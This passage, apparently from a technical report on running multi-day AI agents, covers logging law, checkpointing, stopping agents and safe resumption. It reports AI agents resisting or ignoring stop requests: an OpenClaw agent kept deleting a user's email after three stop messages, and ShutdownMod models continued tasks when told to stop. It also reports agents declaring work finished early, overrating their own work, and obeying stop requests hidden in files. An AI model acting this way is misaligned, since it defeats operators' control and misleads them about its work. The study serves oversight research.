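The EU AI Act will require systems that it classes as high-risk to be technically able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the Act therefore does not expressly require most of the entry shown above.

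Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must keep any logs they control for the same minimum period. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods. A deployer using a hosted agent service would need to make sure its sessions are not deleted too early.

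None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them:

| System | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
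| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant design change |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amendment left the logging articles unchanged, but it allows the Commission to limit some requirements for Annex I products where other EU product laws give equivalent protection.

An agent that spends three days screening job applications would probably fall under Annex III, while one that migrates an ordinary company database usually would not. There is also no settled definition of an adequate log. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, has appeared. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs and tool calls will not be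 enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation and oversight. Article 12 is worded generally enough to allow that reading but does not require it.

### Storing the log and reading it

The three-day run in the first section made 12,960 tool calls. If each entry takes up 4 KB, about two pages of plain text, the log comes to

12,960 × 4 KB = 51,840 KB, or about 52 MB.

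Storage cost is a poor reason to discard log entries. An agent that worked without a break for six months would produce about 3.2 GB of logs, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Some tool results are much longer than two pages, but even at 100 KB per entry, a three-day run would need only 1.3 GB.

Reading them is another matter. At ten seconds per entry, a person would need

12,960 × 10 seconds = 129,600 seconds, or 36 hours.

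That is four and a half eight-hour working days of reading for a run that took three days. Ten seconds is enough time to read a command that lists a folder, but far too little for a 200-line script. Logging system-level events adds more to read. When Zheng and colleagues monitored a team of six coding agents, 3,153 events remained after merging, which would take nearly nine hours to read at the same pace.

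Most investigators will therefore search the log instead of reading it through. If one call in a hundred used a credential for an outside service, a filter on the credential field would leave about 130 entries, which would take 22 minutes to read. A filter on tool names would be less reliable, because it would list a script called `cleanup.sh` as an ordinary command no matter how many files the script deleted.

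## Saving the state of a run

Once the operator has used the log to find the tool call that damaged the data, they need a copy of the run from before that call. Rebuilding it from the log would mean repeating every command since the start, which is slow and could send the same emails twice. A checkpoint saves the state directly. How useful it is depends on what it contains, when the harness took it and whether it still exists when someone needs it.

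### What a checkpoint has to contain

A harness can restore three parts of a run: the agent's context, the files in the sandbox, and the running processes with their memory. People often forget the processes. A running program keeps files open, holds code it loaded earlier, and relies on the packages that were installed when it started.

Suppose an agent is changing how a web shop rounds prices. It edits the code and restarts the test server, which loads the new version into memory. The tests fail, so the agent resets the files with Git. The old code is back on disk, but the server is still running the new code, so the next test fails too. The agent may conclude that the original code was faulty and try to fix it. Restoring only the server's memory causes the opposite problem, because the old program then works on the changed files.

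In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how often incomplete checkpoints fail. From Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line jobs for agents, they chose 50 tasks that an agent had already completed in a clean run. They interrupted each run once at a random point and tried three ways of recovering. They did this experiment in two versions, one where they replayed the agent's recorded actions and one where a live model carried on with the task.

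| State restored | Tasks solved in replay | Tasks solved by a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| None (restart from the beginning) | 100% | 100% |

Restarting always worked but took 1.55 to 1.81 times as long as a run without a failure. A live model could sometimes repair an incomplete environment, which helped when only the conversation had been restored. When the files were restored too, the live model did worse than the replay. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed missing state and disturbed the run further by trying to fix it. In their main evaluation, a system that also restored processes recovered every task. These tasks rely heavily on the command line, so that system's advantage is probably smaller for an agent that only edits documents.

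Products in everyday use often save less than this. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Checkpointing* documents how Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, saves a run. Inspect saves the agent's messages, chosen folders and the event history, but not running programs or open network connections. It also skips any folder called `.cache`.

Claude Code's checkpoints cover even less of the environment. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, they track edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands such as `sed -i`, which edits a file in place. They would not have covered the cleanup script that reportedly deleted 48,218 files either.

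The saved parts also have to come from the same moment. Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, first blocks new tool calls and waits for unfinished ones to end. It then freezes the sandbox, saves the processes and files, and records its position in the list of calls to outside services. Planarian marks the checkpoint as valid only if every step succeeds. Each checkpoint includes a description of the state and of what happened in earlier attempts that started from it, which helps a person or an agent choose which checkpoint to return to.

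### Git, filesystem, process and machine snapshots

Git is the option with the least overhead for saving code, and each commit includes a message explaining the change. But Git restores only the files it tracks. A reset normally leaves installed packages, temporary files, a local test database and running processes as they are.

A filesystem snapshot covers all the files on a volume. It is fast because it uses copy-on-write, which leaves the old data in place and copies a block only when something changes it. Wu and colleagues measured at most 22 milliseconds per snapshot with ZFS, a filesystem with this feature built in.

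Saving processes takes more resources. The standard Linux tool, CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), freezes a group of processes and writes their memory, open-file records and related system state to disk. It can restore the processes later, but it does not save the contents of their files. *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying live desktop environments, describes CRIU as suitable for recovery but too slow for agents that branch constantly. Saving takes longer as the amount of memory and the number of agents sharing a machine increase. Wu and colleagues measured 47 seconds when 64 sandboxes with 1 GB of memory each were saved at once.

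A whole-machine snapshot saves the memory of a virtual machine, including its operating system. This captures processes that a narrower tool might miss, but *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that cloning such a machine means writing all its memory to storage and reading it back. Some systems need a separate snapshot of the disk. The times below are typical figures from *DeltaBox*, except CRIU's restore time, which is an average from that paper's experiments.

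| Method | Saves | Leaves out | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git working copy | Tracked files | Processes, untracked files | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Filesystem snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | All files on the volume | Processes | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| CRIU | Processes and their memory | File contents | 0.1–1 s | About 0.1 s |
| Machine snapshot (Firecracker) | All memory in the virtual machine | The disk, unless saved separately | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |

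Saving only when something has changed can reduce the overhead. Wu and colleagues found that more than 75% of agent turns left nothing that a recovery would need, often because the agent had only read a file. The tool's name isn't enough to identify these turns, since 60% of the calls in their Terminal-Bench runs used the same general-purpose shell tool. Their system, Crab, watches the operating system for changed files and processes after each turn, then saves the files, the processes, both or neither. With one crash per task, runs with Crab took at most 1.9% longer than runs with no crashes and no checkpoints.

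### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

*DeltaBox* makes saving faster. Its developers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei studied agents repairing software and found that an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory. A full copy after each step would therefore mostly duplicate the previous checkpoint.

DeltaBox stores files in a stack of layers. The agent writes to the top layer, and a checkpoint freezes that layer and puts an empty one above it. When the agent next edits a file from a frozen layer, only the affected 4 KB blocks go into the new layer. To restore a checkpoint, DeltaBox switches back to the layers that existed when it was taken, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Ordinary layered filesystems can't change the stack after they start, so the developers had to modify one to allow switching while programs still had files open.

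DeltaBox saves memory state with `fork`, which duplicates a running process. The duplicate shares the original's memory at first, and the system copies a section only when either process changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template. To restore the saved state, DeltaBox kills the current process and forks a new one from the template. It also writes a CRIU image to disk in the background, in case the template is no longer in memory.

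DeltaBox saves the agent's state while the agent is waiting for the model's next response, so the average save of 10.83 milliseconds causes no delay. The agent has to wait for a restore, but this takes an average of only 1.86 milliseconds from a template or 9.29 milliseconds from the disk image.

DeltaBox's developers compared it with five alternatives on recorded runs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. In each run, an agent tried different fixes, saving its state about 26 times and restoring an earlier one about 28 times.

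| System | Method | Mean save | Mean restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and replay | Copies the original files, then repeats recorded commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |
| Firecracker with disk snapshots | Saves changes to machine memory and disk | 648 ms | 2,568 ms |
| CRIU with file copies | Saves changed process memory and copies files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
| CubeSandbox | Takes incremental machine snapshots | 840 ms | 644 ms |
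| E2B | Takes incremental machine snapshots | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | Switches file layers and forks processes | 10.8 ms | 1.9 ms |

In full runs, DeltaBox added 1–2% to the time spent on model responses and actions, while E2B added 64–86% and CubeSandbox 74–104%. The comparison favors DeltaBox because this kind of search constantly restores old states. Someone who rolls back a three-day run once would hardly notice whether the rollback took two milliseconds or fourteen seconds.

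Fast saves are more useful in such a run. If E2B took 1.072 seconds to save after each of the 12,960 tool calls in the earlier example, the agent would spend nearly four hours waiting. DeltaBox would take about 140 seconds in total for the same number of saves, and all of them would happen while the model was generating its responses.

DeltaBox has some limits that matter more over several days. Templates take up memory, and without cleanup the total grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can cap the number of templates and fall back on the slower disk images. It also uses disk images for programs with several threads, which can crash or freeze when forked.

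Its checkpoints leave out files outside the task's repository and, like any sandbox checkpoint, effects outside the sandbox. The images and file layers are stored on the sandbox's own disk, so an operator would have to copy them elsewhere to keep them if that disk were lost.

### Handing the context to the next session

A conversation takes up little storage, so a harness can easily save all of it. But a multi-day conversation is too long for the model's context, so the next session has to start from something shorter.

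Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent working across many sessions to a software project where engineers work in shifts and remember nothing from the shift before. When Anthropic asked Claude to build a copy of its own chat website, Claude repeatedly attempted too much in one session and ran out of context halfway through a feature, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. Later in the project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the site existed, and declare the job finished.

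Anthropic's solution was to keep the project's state in files. The first session, which Anthropic calls the initializer, writes a progress file called `claude-progress.txt`, a list of features and a script that starts the development environment. It then makes an initial Git commit. For the chat website, the list contained more than 200 features, each with test steps and a `passes` field initially set to false.

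In each later session, the agent reads the notes and the Git history, builds one feature, tests it, commits the code and updates the notes. The agent may change only the `passes` field in the feature list, according to Seven Mental's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post. The list uses JSON, a structured data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite JSON, according to AI Engineer.

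The feature list helps stop agents from finishing too early, since 60 features still marked false are hard to overlook. But the list is only as reliable as the tests. In a later post on harness design, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. If an agent wrongly marks a feature as passing, the next session will probably skip it.

Many harnesses instead keep the same session going by summarising its older messages, which is called compaction. Suppose a user says in hour 3 that the agent must not change the 2019 invoices because auditors are using them. In hour 9 the harness compacts the conversation and keeps only the fact that the agent is migrating invoices, so the agent rewrites the 2019 records in hour 20.

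Restoring a checkpoint from hour 12 would undo the changes inside the sandbox, but it would bring back the summary that lacks the warning, so the agent could make the same mistake again. The operator would have to return to a checkpoint from before hour 9, or find the instruction in the session log and add it to the context. A lasting restriction is safer in a file that the harness loads after every compaction and restart.

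Anthropic's harness originally used context resets, in which a new agent starts with an empty context and a handover file. Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed them because it tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, and compaction did not fix this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, so Anthropic removed the resets, which it called "dead weight", and let one session continue with automatic compaction.

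With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into one-feature sprints. It kept a separate agent to plan the product, because without one the builder attempted too little. It kept an agent to test the result, but moved the test to the end of the run and found it useful only for tasks the builder could not do reliably alone. Models still sometimes find an excuse to stop early, so Anthropic's guide to long-running tasks recommends a loop that asks the agent whether it has really finished.

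These files are useful after a crash, even if a newer model doesn't need them to stay on track. A person can also read a progress file in a few minutes, but couldn't read several days of conversation that quickly.

### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time but reduce the work lost in a failure. Supercomputer engineers have faced this trade-off for decades, and a formula John Young published in 1974 gives a good first estimate of how often to save.

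Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, M the average time between failures and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a fraction C/T of the run. A failure happens on average halfway through an interval, so it destroys T/2 of work, and this happens once every M. The total fraction of time lost is therefore about

C/T + T/(2M).

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

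T = √(2 × C × M).

If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and failures occur every 6 hours (21,600 seconds), then

T = √(2 × 30 × 21,600) ≈ 1,138 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

At the best interval, checkpoints and lost work take up about 5.3% of the run. Saving every hour would raise this share to 9.2%, and every five minutes to 10.7%. If a checkpoint takes only 0.05 seconds, the best interval falls to about 46 seconds and the share to 0.2%.

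Few operators know M for their agents, and the 6 hours used here is an assumption. Errors in M are less serious because the best interval depends on its square root. If failures actually came once a day, M would be four times as long, but the best interval would only double, to 38 minutes.

An agent that makes a call every 20 seconds would save after every second or third call under the 46-second schedule. A harness usually has to wait for the current call to finish before saving. UK AISI notes that a ten-minute command delays Inspect's next checkpoint until the command ends. By default, Inspect also continues after a failed save and only records a warning, so if an operator ignores the warnings, the newest checkpoint could be many hours old.

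The risk in an agent's work varies from minute to minute, but the formula assumes it is constant. Reading files for an hour puts little at risk, while a single migration script can damage a whole database. A harness should therefore also save just before a destructive command, even if no save is scheduled then.

### How long to keep checkpoints

Young's formula also assumes that someone notices a failure at once. This is true of most crashes, but nobody may notice wrongly rounded prices until a customer complains. Every checkpoint saved in the meantime contains the wrong prices.

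Aupy, Benoit and colleagues studied the same problem in supercomputers, where faulty hardware can corrupt data without stopping the program (*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, 2013). They proved that late detection leaves the best interval between checkpoints essentially unchanged if the system keeps every checkpoint. The delay adds to the time lost to each error, but saving more or less often would not shorten the delay.

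*Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) gives a different best interval when detection takes longer than the time between checkpoints. This interval is slightly longer than the detection time. If a mistake surfaced after 60 hours, a three-day run would have about one checkpoint. Keeping old checkpoints works much better for agents.

To have a clean copy when someone finds a mistake, an operator needs to keep checkpoints for at least

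time until detection + interval between checkpoints + time needed to respond.

A hypothetical three-day run saves a checkpoint every 19 minutes and keeps each one for 24 hours. The agent corrupts a table in hour 10, but nobody notices until hour 70. The operator then has about 76 checkpoints, but the oldest dates from hour 46 and all of them contain the corrupted table. The last clean checkpoint, taken shortly before hour 10, expired around hour 34.

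Keeping checkpoints for 60 hours and 19 minutes, plus some time to respond, would have saved a clean copy. The operator would have had about 190 checkpoints to choose from. If the log does not show when the mistake happened, the operator can find the last clean checkpoint in about eight tests by testing the middle one and repeatedly halving the range.

Limiting the number of checkpoints kept can be worse than limiting how long they are kept, because saving more often shortens the period they cover. Aupy and colleagues calculated this for a machine that keeps three checkpoints, has an error about every 9 hours and takes about 17 minutes on average to detect it. When each save took ten minutes, the risk during a ten-day job that an error would go undetected until every checkpoint saved before it had been deleted was 1 in 2,617. When each save took one minute, the recommended interval between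 saves fell from about 100 minutes to under 35, and the risk rose to 1 in 2.

Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each user prompt, so an agent that works for three days on a single prompt would have only one, from before it started. According to Anthropic, Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. If it created checkpoints at regular intervals instead, 100 of them would cover almost 32 hours at 19-minute intervals but only 77 minutes at 46-second intervals.

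If a system saves a checkpoint every 46 seconds and keeps each one for a week, it will store about 13,000. An operator could instead keep all checkpoints for three hours, one per hour for the rest of the first day and one every six hours for the rest of the week, or about 280 in total. An operator who returns to an old state could then lose up to six extra hours of good work. When a system saves only changes, a later checkpoint may depend on an earlier one, so the earlier one can't always be deleted safely. *DeltaBox* deletes an image only if no checkpoint it still needs depends on that image.

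Aupy and colleagues also analysed systems that check the data just before saving. If the check catches every error, every checkpoint is clean and the operator never has to go back further than the latest one. An agent's tests are less dependable, since a database full of wrong prices will pass a test suite that never checks rounding. A checkpoint that passed its tests is worth keeping longer, but it does not make the older ones safe to delete.

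Deleting checkpoints at the end of a run is also risky. By default, UK AISI's Inspect removes all checkpoints once an evaluation completes successfully, which makes sense because they are meant for recovering from crashes. But when an agent changes real data, a successful finish shows only that nothing stopped the run. The operator should keep the checkpoints until someone has reviewed the work and used it long enough for hidden mistakes to appear.

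## Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Checkpoints help after the damage is done, but stopping an agent soon after someone notices a mistake leaves less to repair. In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, sent an agent three messages telling it to stop deleting her email. It kept deleting until she reached the computer it was running on.

### The OpenClaw email case

Yue was running OpenClaw, an agent program, on a Mac mini. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her explanation of what went wrong. The workflow had gone well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the harness compacted the conversation and lost the instruction to wait.

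At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". It stopped only when Yue killed all the processes on the machine, according to a message quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

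It is unclear why the messages had no effect. PC Gamer quotes a reply on X saying that the single word "stop" aborts whatever OpenClaw is doing, and that users must repeat it if several tasks are queued. If that is right, the harness may have treated "Stop don't do anything" as ordinary text for the model. The messages may also have waited behind a running task, or the model may have read them and carried on. A stop button removes most of this uncertainty because it doesn't depend on how the harness interprets a message or whether the model follows it.

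### From the stop request to the last process

Suppose an agent is running a cleanup script and its operator types "stop" on a phone. The message goes to the harness, which may hold it until the current tool call ends. The model then reads the message, and if it replies without making another tool call, the loop ends.

When an operator presses a stop button, the harness can end the agent's loop without input from the model. But a script the agent started is a separate process and may keep running. The script may also have started other programs, and one of those may have sent a request to a cloud service. The service will carry out that request whatever happens in the sandbox. An operator can intervene at several points in this sequence.

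| Method | How soon it acts | What it may leave half done | Can the run continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the model | At the next model step, if the model complies | The current task | Yes, with another message |
| Halt by the harness between steps | When the current tool call ends | The agent's plan | Yes, from the session log |
| Killing the running command | Usually within seconds | Files or records that the command was changing | Yes, after someone checks them |
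| Freezing the sandbox | Usually within a second | Exchanges with outside services | Yes, though some connections may have timed out |
| Revoking credentials | At the next request, or when the token expires | Operations that need several requests | Only with new credentials |

Sending an agent a message can be far too slow a way to stop it. If Craig's agent ran its 103-second cleanup script as a single tool call, the model could not have received a message until the files were gone. A harness that waits for the current call to finish before stopping the agent would have been just as late. Killing the script early would have saved most of the files.

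Operating systems offer a gentle way and a forced way to stop a program. The gentle signal lets the program finish writing a file and clean up, but the program can ignore it. The forced signal ends the program immediately, with no cleanup. A harness can send the gentle signal first and the forced one a few seconds later. It also has to stop any other programs that the program started, or those may keep running.

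Freezing stops every process in the sandbox from running but leaves their memory intact. The operator can then inspect the files before deciding whether to continue. Revoking a credential takes effect at the outside service, so it also blocks a copy of the agent running elsewhere. The delay depends on the service. Some services check each token against a central list, while others accept a signed token until it expires, and a database may leave existing connections open after a password change. No method recalls a request that a service has already carried out, such as the one that deleted PocketOS's volume in nine seconds.

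*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stops that work outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges, and a range of responses from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating or ending it. Yue had nothing between sending a chat message and killing everything. Freezing the agent is usually the best first step for an operator who suspects a problem but isn't sure, because a false alarm then does little harm. If the agent may have work running outside the sandbox, the operator should also revoke its credentials.

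### Safe stopping points

A safe stopping point is a moment when the data is consistent and the log records which steps are finished. An agent can often stop safely between two tool calls, but not if the first call takes a website offline and the second brings it back.

Commands can have safe points too. Suppose a script converts 100,000 prices from euros to cents by multiplying each by 100, and someone kills it after 40,000. If the script kept no record of its progress, a stored value of 1,250 could be a converted €12.50 or an unconverted €1,250.

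The script could instead make all the changes in one database transaction. If it stopped partway, the database would discard the unfinished work, but a stop near the end would waste almost the whole job. A compromise is to convert 1,000 prices per transaction and record the last row converted in the same transaction. A stop then loses at most one batch out of 100, and the script can continue from the recorded row.

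Whether to wait for a safe point depends on why the operator is stopping the agent. For an overnight pause, it makes sense to let the current batch finish. If the agent is deleting the wrong files, stopping it immediately saves the ones it hasn't deleted yet.

### Work that outlives the stop

Agents often delegate part of a job to subagents that run their own loops, so halting the parent's loop does not necessarily halt theirs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for reliable tracking of every sub-process that an agent has started or delegated. It also suggests giving some automated monitors permission to stop agents, because monitors can react faster than people.

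Scheduled jobs are easier to miss. If an agent schedules a nightly cleanup for 3 am, the job will run even if someone stops the agent at midnight. On Cloudflare's platform, where schedules survive hibernation, a scheduled task could presumably wake the agent itself. Outside services also keep their own queues. If an agent has handed 500 emails to a mail service, stopping the agent won't stop the emails, so someone has to cancel them at the service. A database server may also finish a long deletion after the program that requested it has stopped.

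In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, an agent commits an "interruption failure" if it receives a clear stop signal and still executes queued actions, publishes results or resumes without clearance. After the signal, the agent may cancel queued work, save a checkpoint and write a status summary.

If the harness blocks every call after a stop, the agent can't cancel the emails, but if it allows calls, it relies on the agent to make only the right ones. In a safer design, the harness keeps its own list of subagents, schedules and outside jobs, and cancels them itself. The operator can then check the outside services' logs for new requests made with the run's credentials.

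### Changing the request without stopping

Users often want an agent to keep working but do something slightly different. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such changes with InterruptBench, a benchmark of 165 web tasks on a forum, a code-hosting site, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map. Zou and colleagues rewrote each request so that the agent needed a later message to get the task right. The later message supplies a missing detail (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision) or removes an unnecessary requirement (a retraction).

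They first ran each task without the message, then replayed the run and inserted the message 60% of the way through. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed with the message and, in brackets, without it, calculated from the paper's case counts.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
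| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Success rates levelled off about ten actions after the message, so giving the agent more time helped little. In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. The agent acknowledged the message and had the new starting point in its context, but it left the old one in the map's "From" field and reported times for the wrong route.

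These results don't show how much of the failure comes from the interruption. No agent received the complete, correct request at the start, so some tasks may have been too hard for the model even without an interruption. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The benchmark is easier than real work in one respect, because its messages never invalidate progress the agent has already made, as a user might by changing a delivery address after the agent has placed the order.

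### Safe interruptibility

The worry that a machine might learn to avoid its off switch predates language-model agents. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied it for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going out therefore earns an average of 0.5 per trip, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

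Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its world. While interrupted, the agent follows a fixed stopping policy, such as standing still or backing away from a cliff. The probability that it takes a given action is

P(action) = θ × I × P_stop(action) + (1 − θ × I) × P_own(action).

P_stop and P_own are the probabilities under the stopping policy and the agent's own policy. I is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption. The factor θ starts below 1, so that constant interruptions don't prevent the agent from exploring, and rises towards 1. A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best without further interruptions.

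Whether this holds depends on how the agent learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Q-learning's target uses the best next action even if an interruption forces a different one, so the interruption doesn't make the state look worse. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa's target includes the forced action. They proved that Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but becomes so if its target instead uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy. They also proved a weaker form of safe interruptibility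 for a modified ideal agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment but can't run on any real computer.

They left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. This matters because developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which are a type of policy search. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes policy gradient as not safely interruptible in its usual form, though a simple change can sometimes fix this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning at the same time.

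The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can reach any state from any other, which is false if it can permanently delete a database. They also concern what an agent learns from interruptions, but a deployed language model usually does not update its weights when someone stops it, so the theory is more relevant to training than to a particular three-day run.

Orseau and Armstrong left for later a problem that is more relevant to multi-day tasks. If an agent knows that someone will stop it at 2 am every night, it should arrange its work so that the stop does little harm. They thought this might need "a completely different solution". A harness can at least give a language-model agent ten minutes' notice to finish its batch and update its progress file.

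### Whether models accept a stop

Experiments published in 2025 suggested that capable models may resist shutdown, but existing tests cover few kinds of task, and models may recognise them as tests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tried to address both problems in *ShutdownMod*. They cut recorded agent runs at ten points, inserted a request to stop, and recorded each model's response. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from the trusted operator. Combining seven models, 150 recorded tasks, ten cut points and six wordings of the request gave 63,000 tests.

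Models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests on software bugs, 3.6% on command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. Biyani and colleagues also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check. In another test on the command-line tasks, they hid a stop request in a file or query result that the agent read. The correct response was to ignore it.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a hidden request |
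|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All the figures in the table are for command-line tasks. A model that readily obeys its operator may also obey a stranger if it can't check who sent an instruction. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests, so anyone able to plant text in its files could probably halt its work. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) found the same problem in a separate benchmark, where seven of twelve models were both stoppable and exploitable because they followed any instruction they received.

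In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the responses that failed to comply came after the check had confirmed the operator's signature, so doubt about the sender does not explain every failure. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After being warned that its token budget was almost gone and told to stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly.

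In the tests without signatures, the model continued with its task in 77% of the non-compliant responses, without refusing or requesting a delay. A harness that checks only for refusals would miss most non-compliant responses.

It isn't clear that agents become harder to stop as a run goes on. On the software bugs, the failure rate rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On the command-line tasks, it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and then fell to 1.9%. These results don't cover multi-day tasks, and in both benchmarks the models responded to recordings without running commands.

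Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published on September 14, 2026, forbids them to resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Users and operators cannot override this rule, and subagents must also obey shutdown instructions. The draft would treat any violation of the code as a failure, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). This addresses models that put the task first, because finishing a task by resisting shutdown would not count as success.

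The word "authorised" does not solve the problem of hidden requests, so the harness has to give the model some way to tell who is asking. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training when it appeared. The company planned to revise the draft after a public consultation and use the new version to guide model development from 2027.

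## Resuming without repeating actions

An agent may pay a supplier shortly before a planned pause or a crash. When it resumes, it may pay again unless it can confirm that the first payment went through.

### Replaying recorded results

Software engineers deal with much of this problem through durable execution, which lets a program continue after a crash without redoing finished work. Temporal is one such system, and its *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as an example. The program adds up the prices, looks up the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes and sends a bill.

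Whenever the program requests something from outside, such as the distance, Temporal stores the request and its result in a database. If the machine crashes after the wait but before the program sends the bill, another machine runs the program again from the first line. When the program reaches the distance lookup, Temporal returns the recorded distance. The program then skips the wait because the timer is already recorded as finished. After the last recorded event, Temporal resumes carrying out the program's requests, and the program sends the bill.

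This works only if the program makes the same requests in the same order every time. Temporal gives the example of a program that draws a random number and sleeps for four hours if the number is 50 or more. On the first run it draws 84 and sleeps. During replay it draws 14 and goes straight to the next task, but the history has a timer at that point. Temporal cannot match the task to the timer, so the replay fails.

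Like that random number, a hosted model's answer to the same prompt can change between runs, even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove randomness. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) attributes this to rounding, which depends on the order of the arithmetic and on how many requests the provider processes together. A local model with a fixed seed replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time, but that doesn't help an agent that uses a hosted model.

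The usual solution is to record the model's responses too. In its *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, Temporal replays the agent loop and treats each model call as an outside request with a stored result. *AgentRewind* also takes earlier model responses and tool results from its log, and calls the model only when it reaches the chosen checkpoint.

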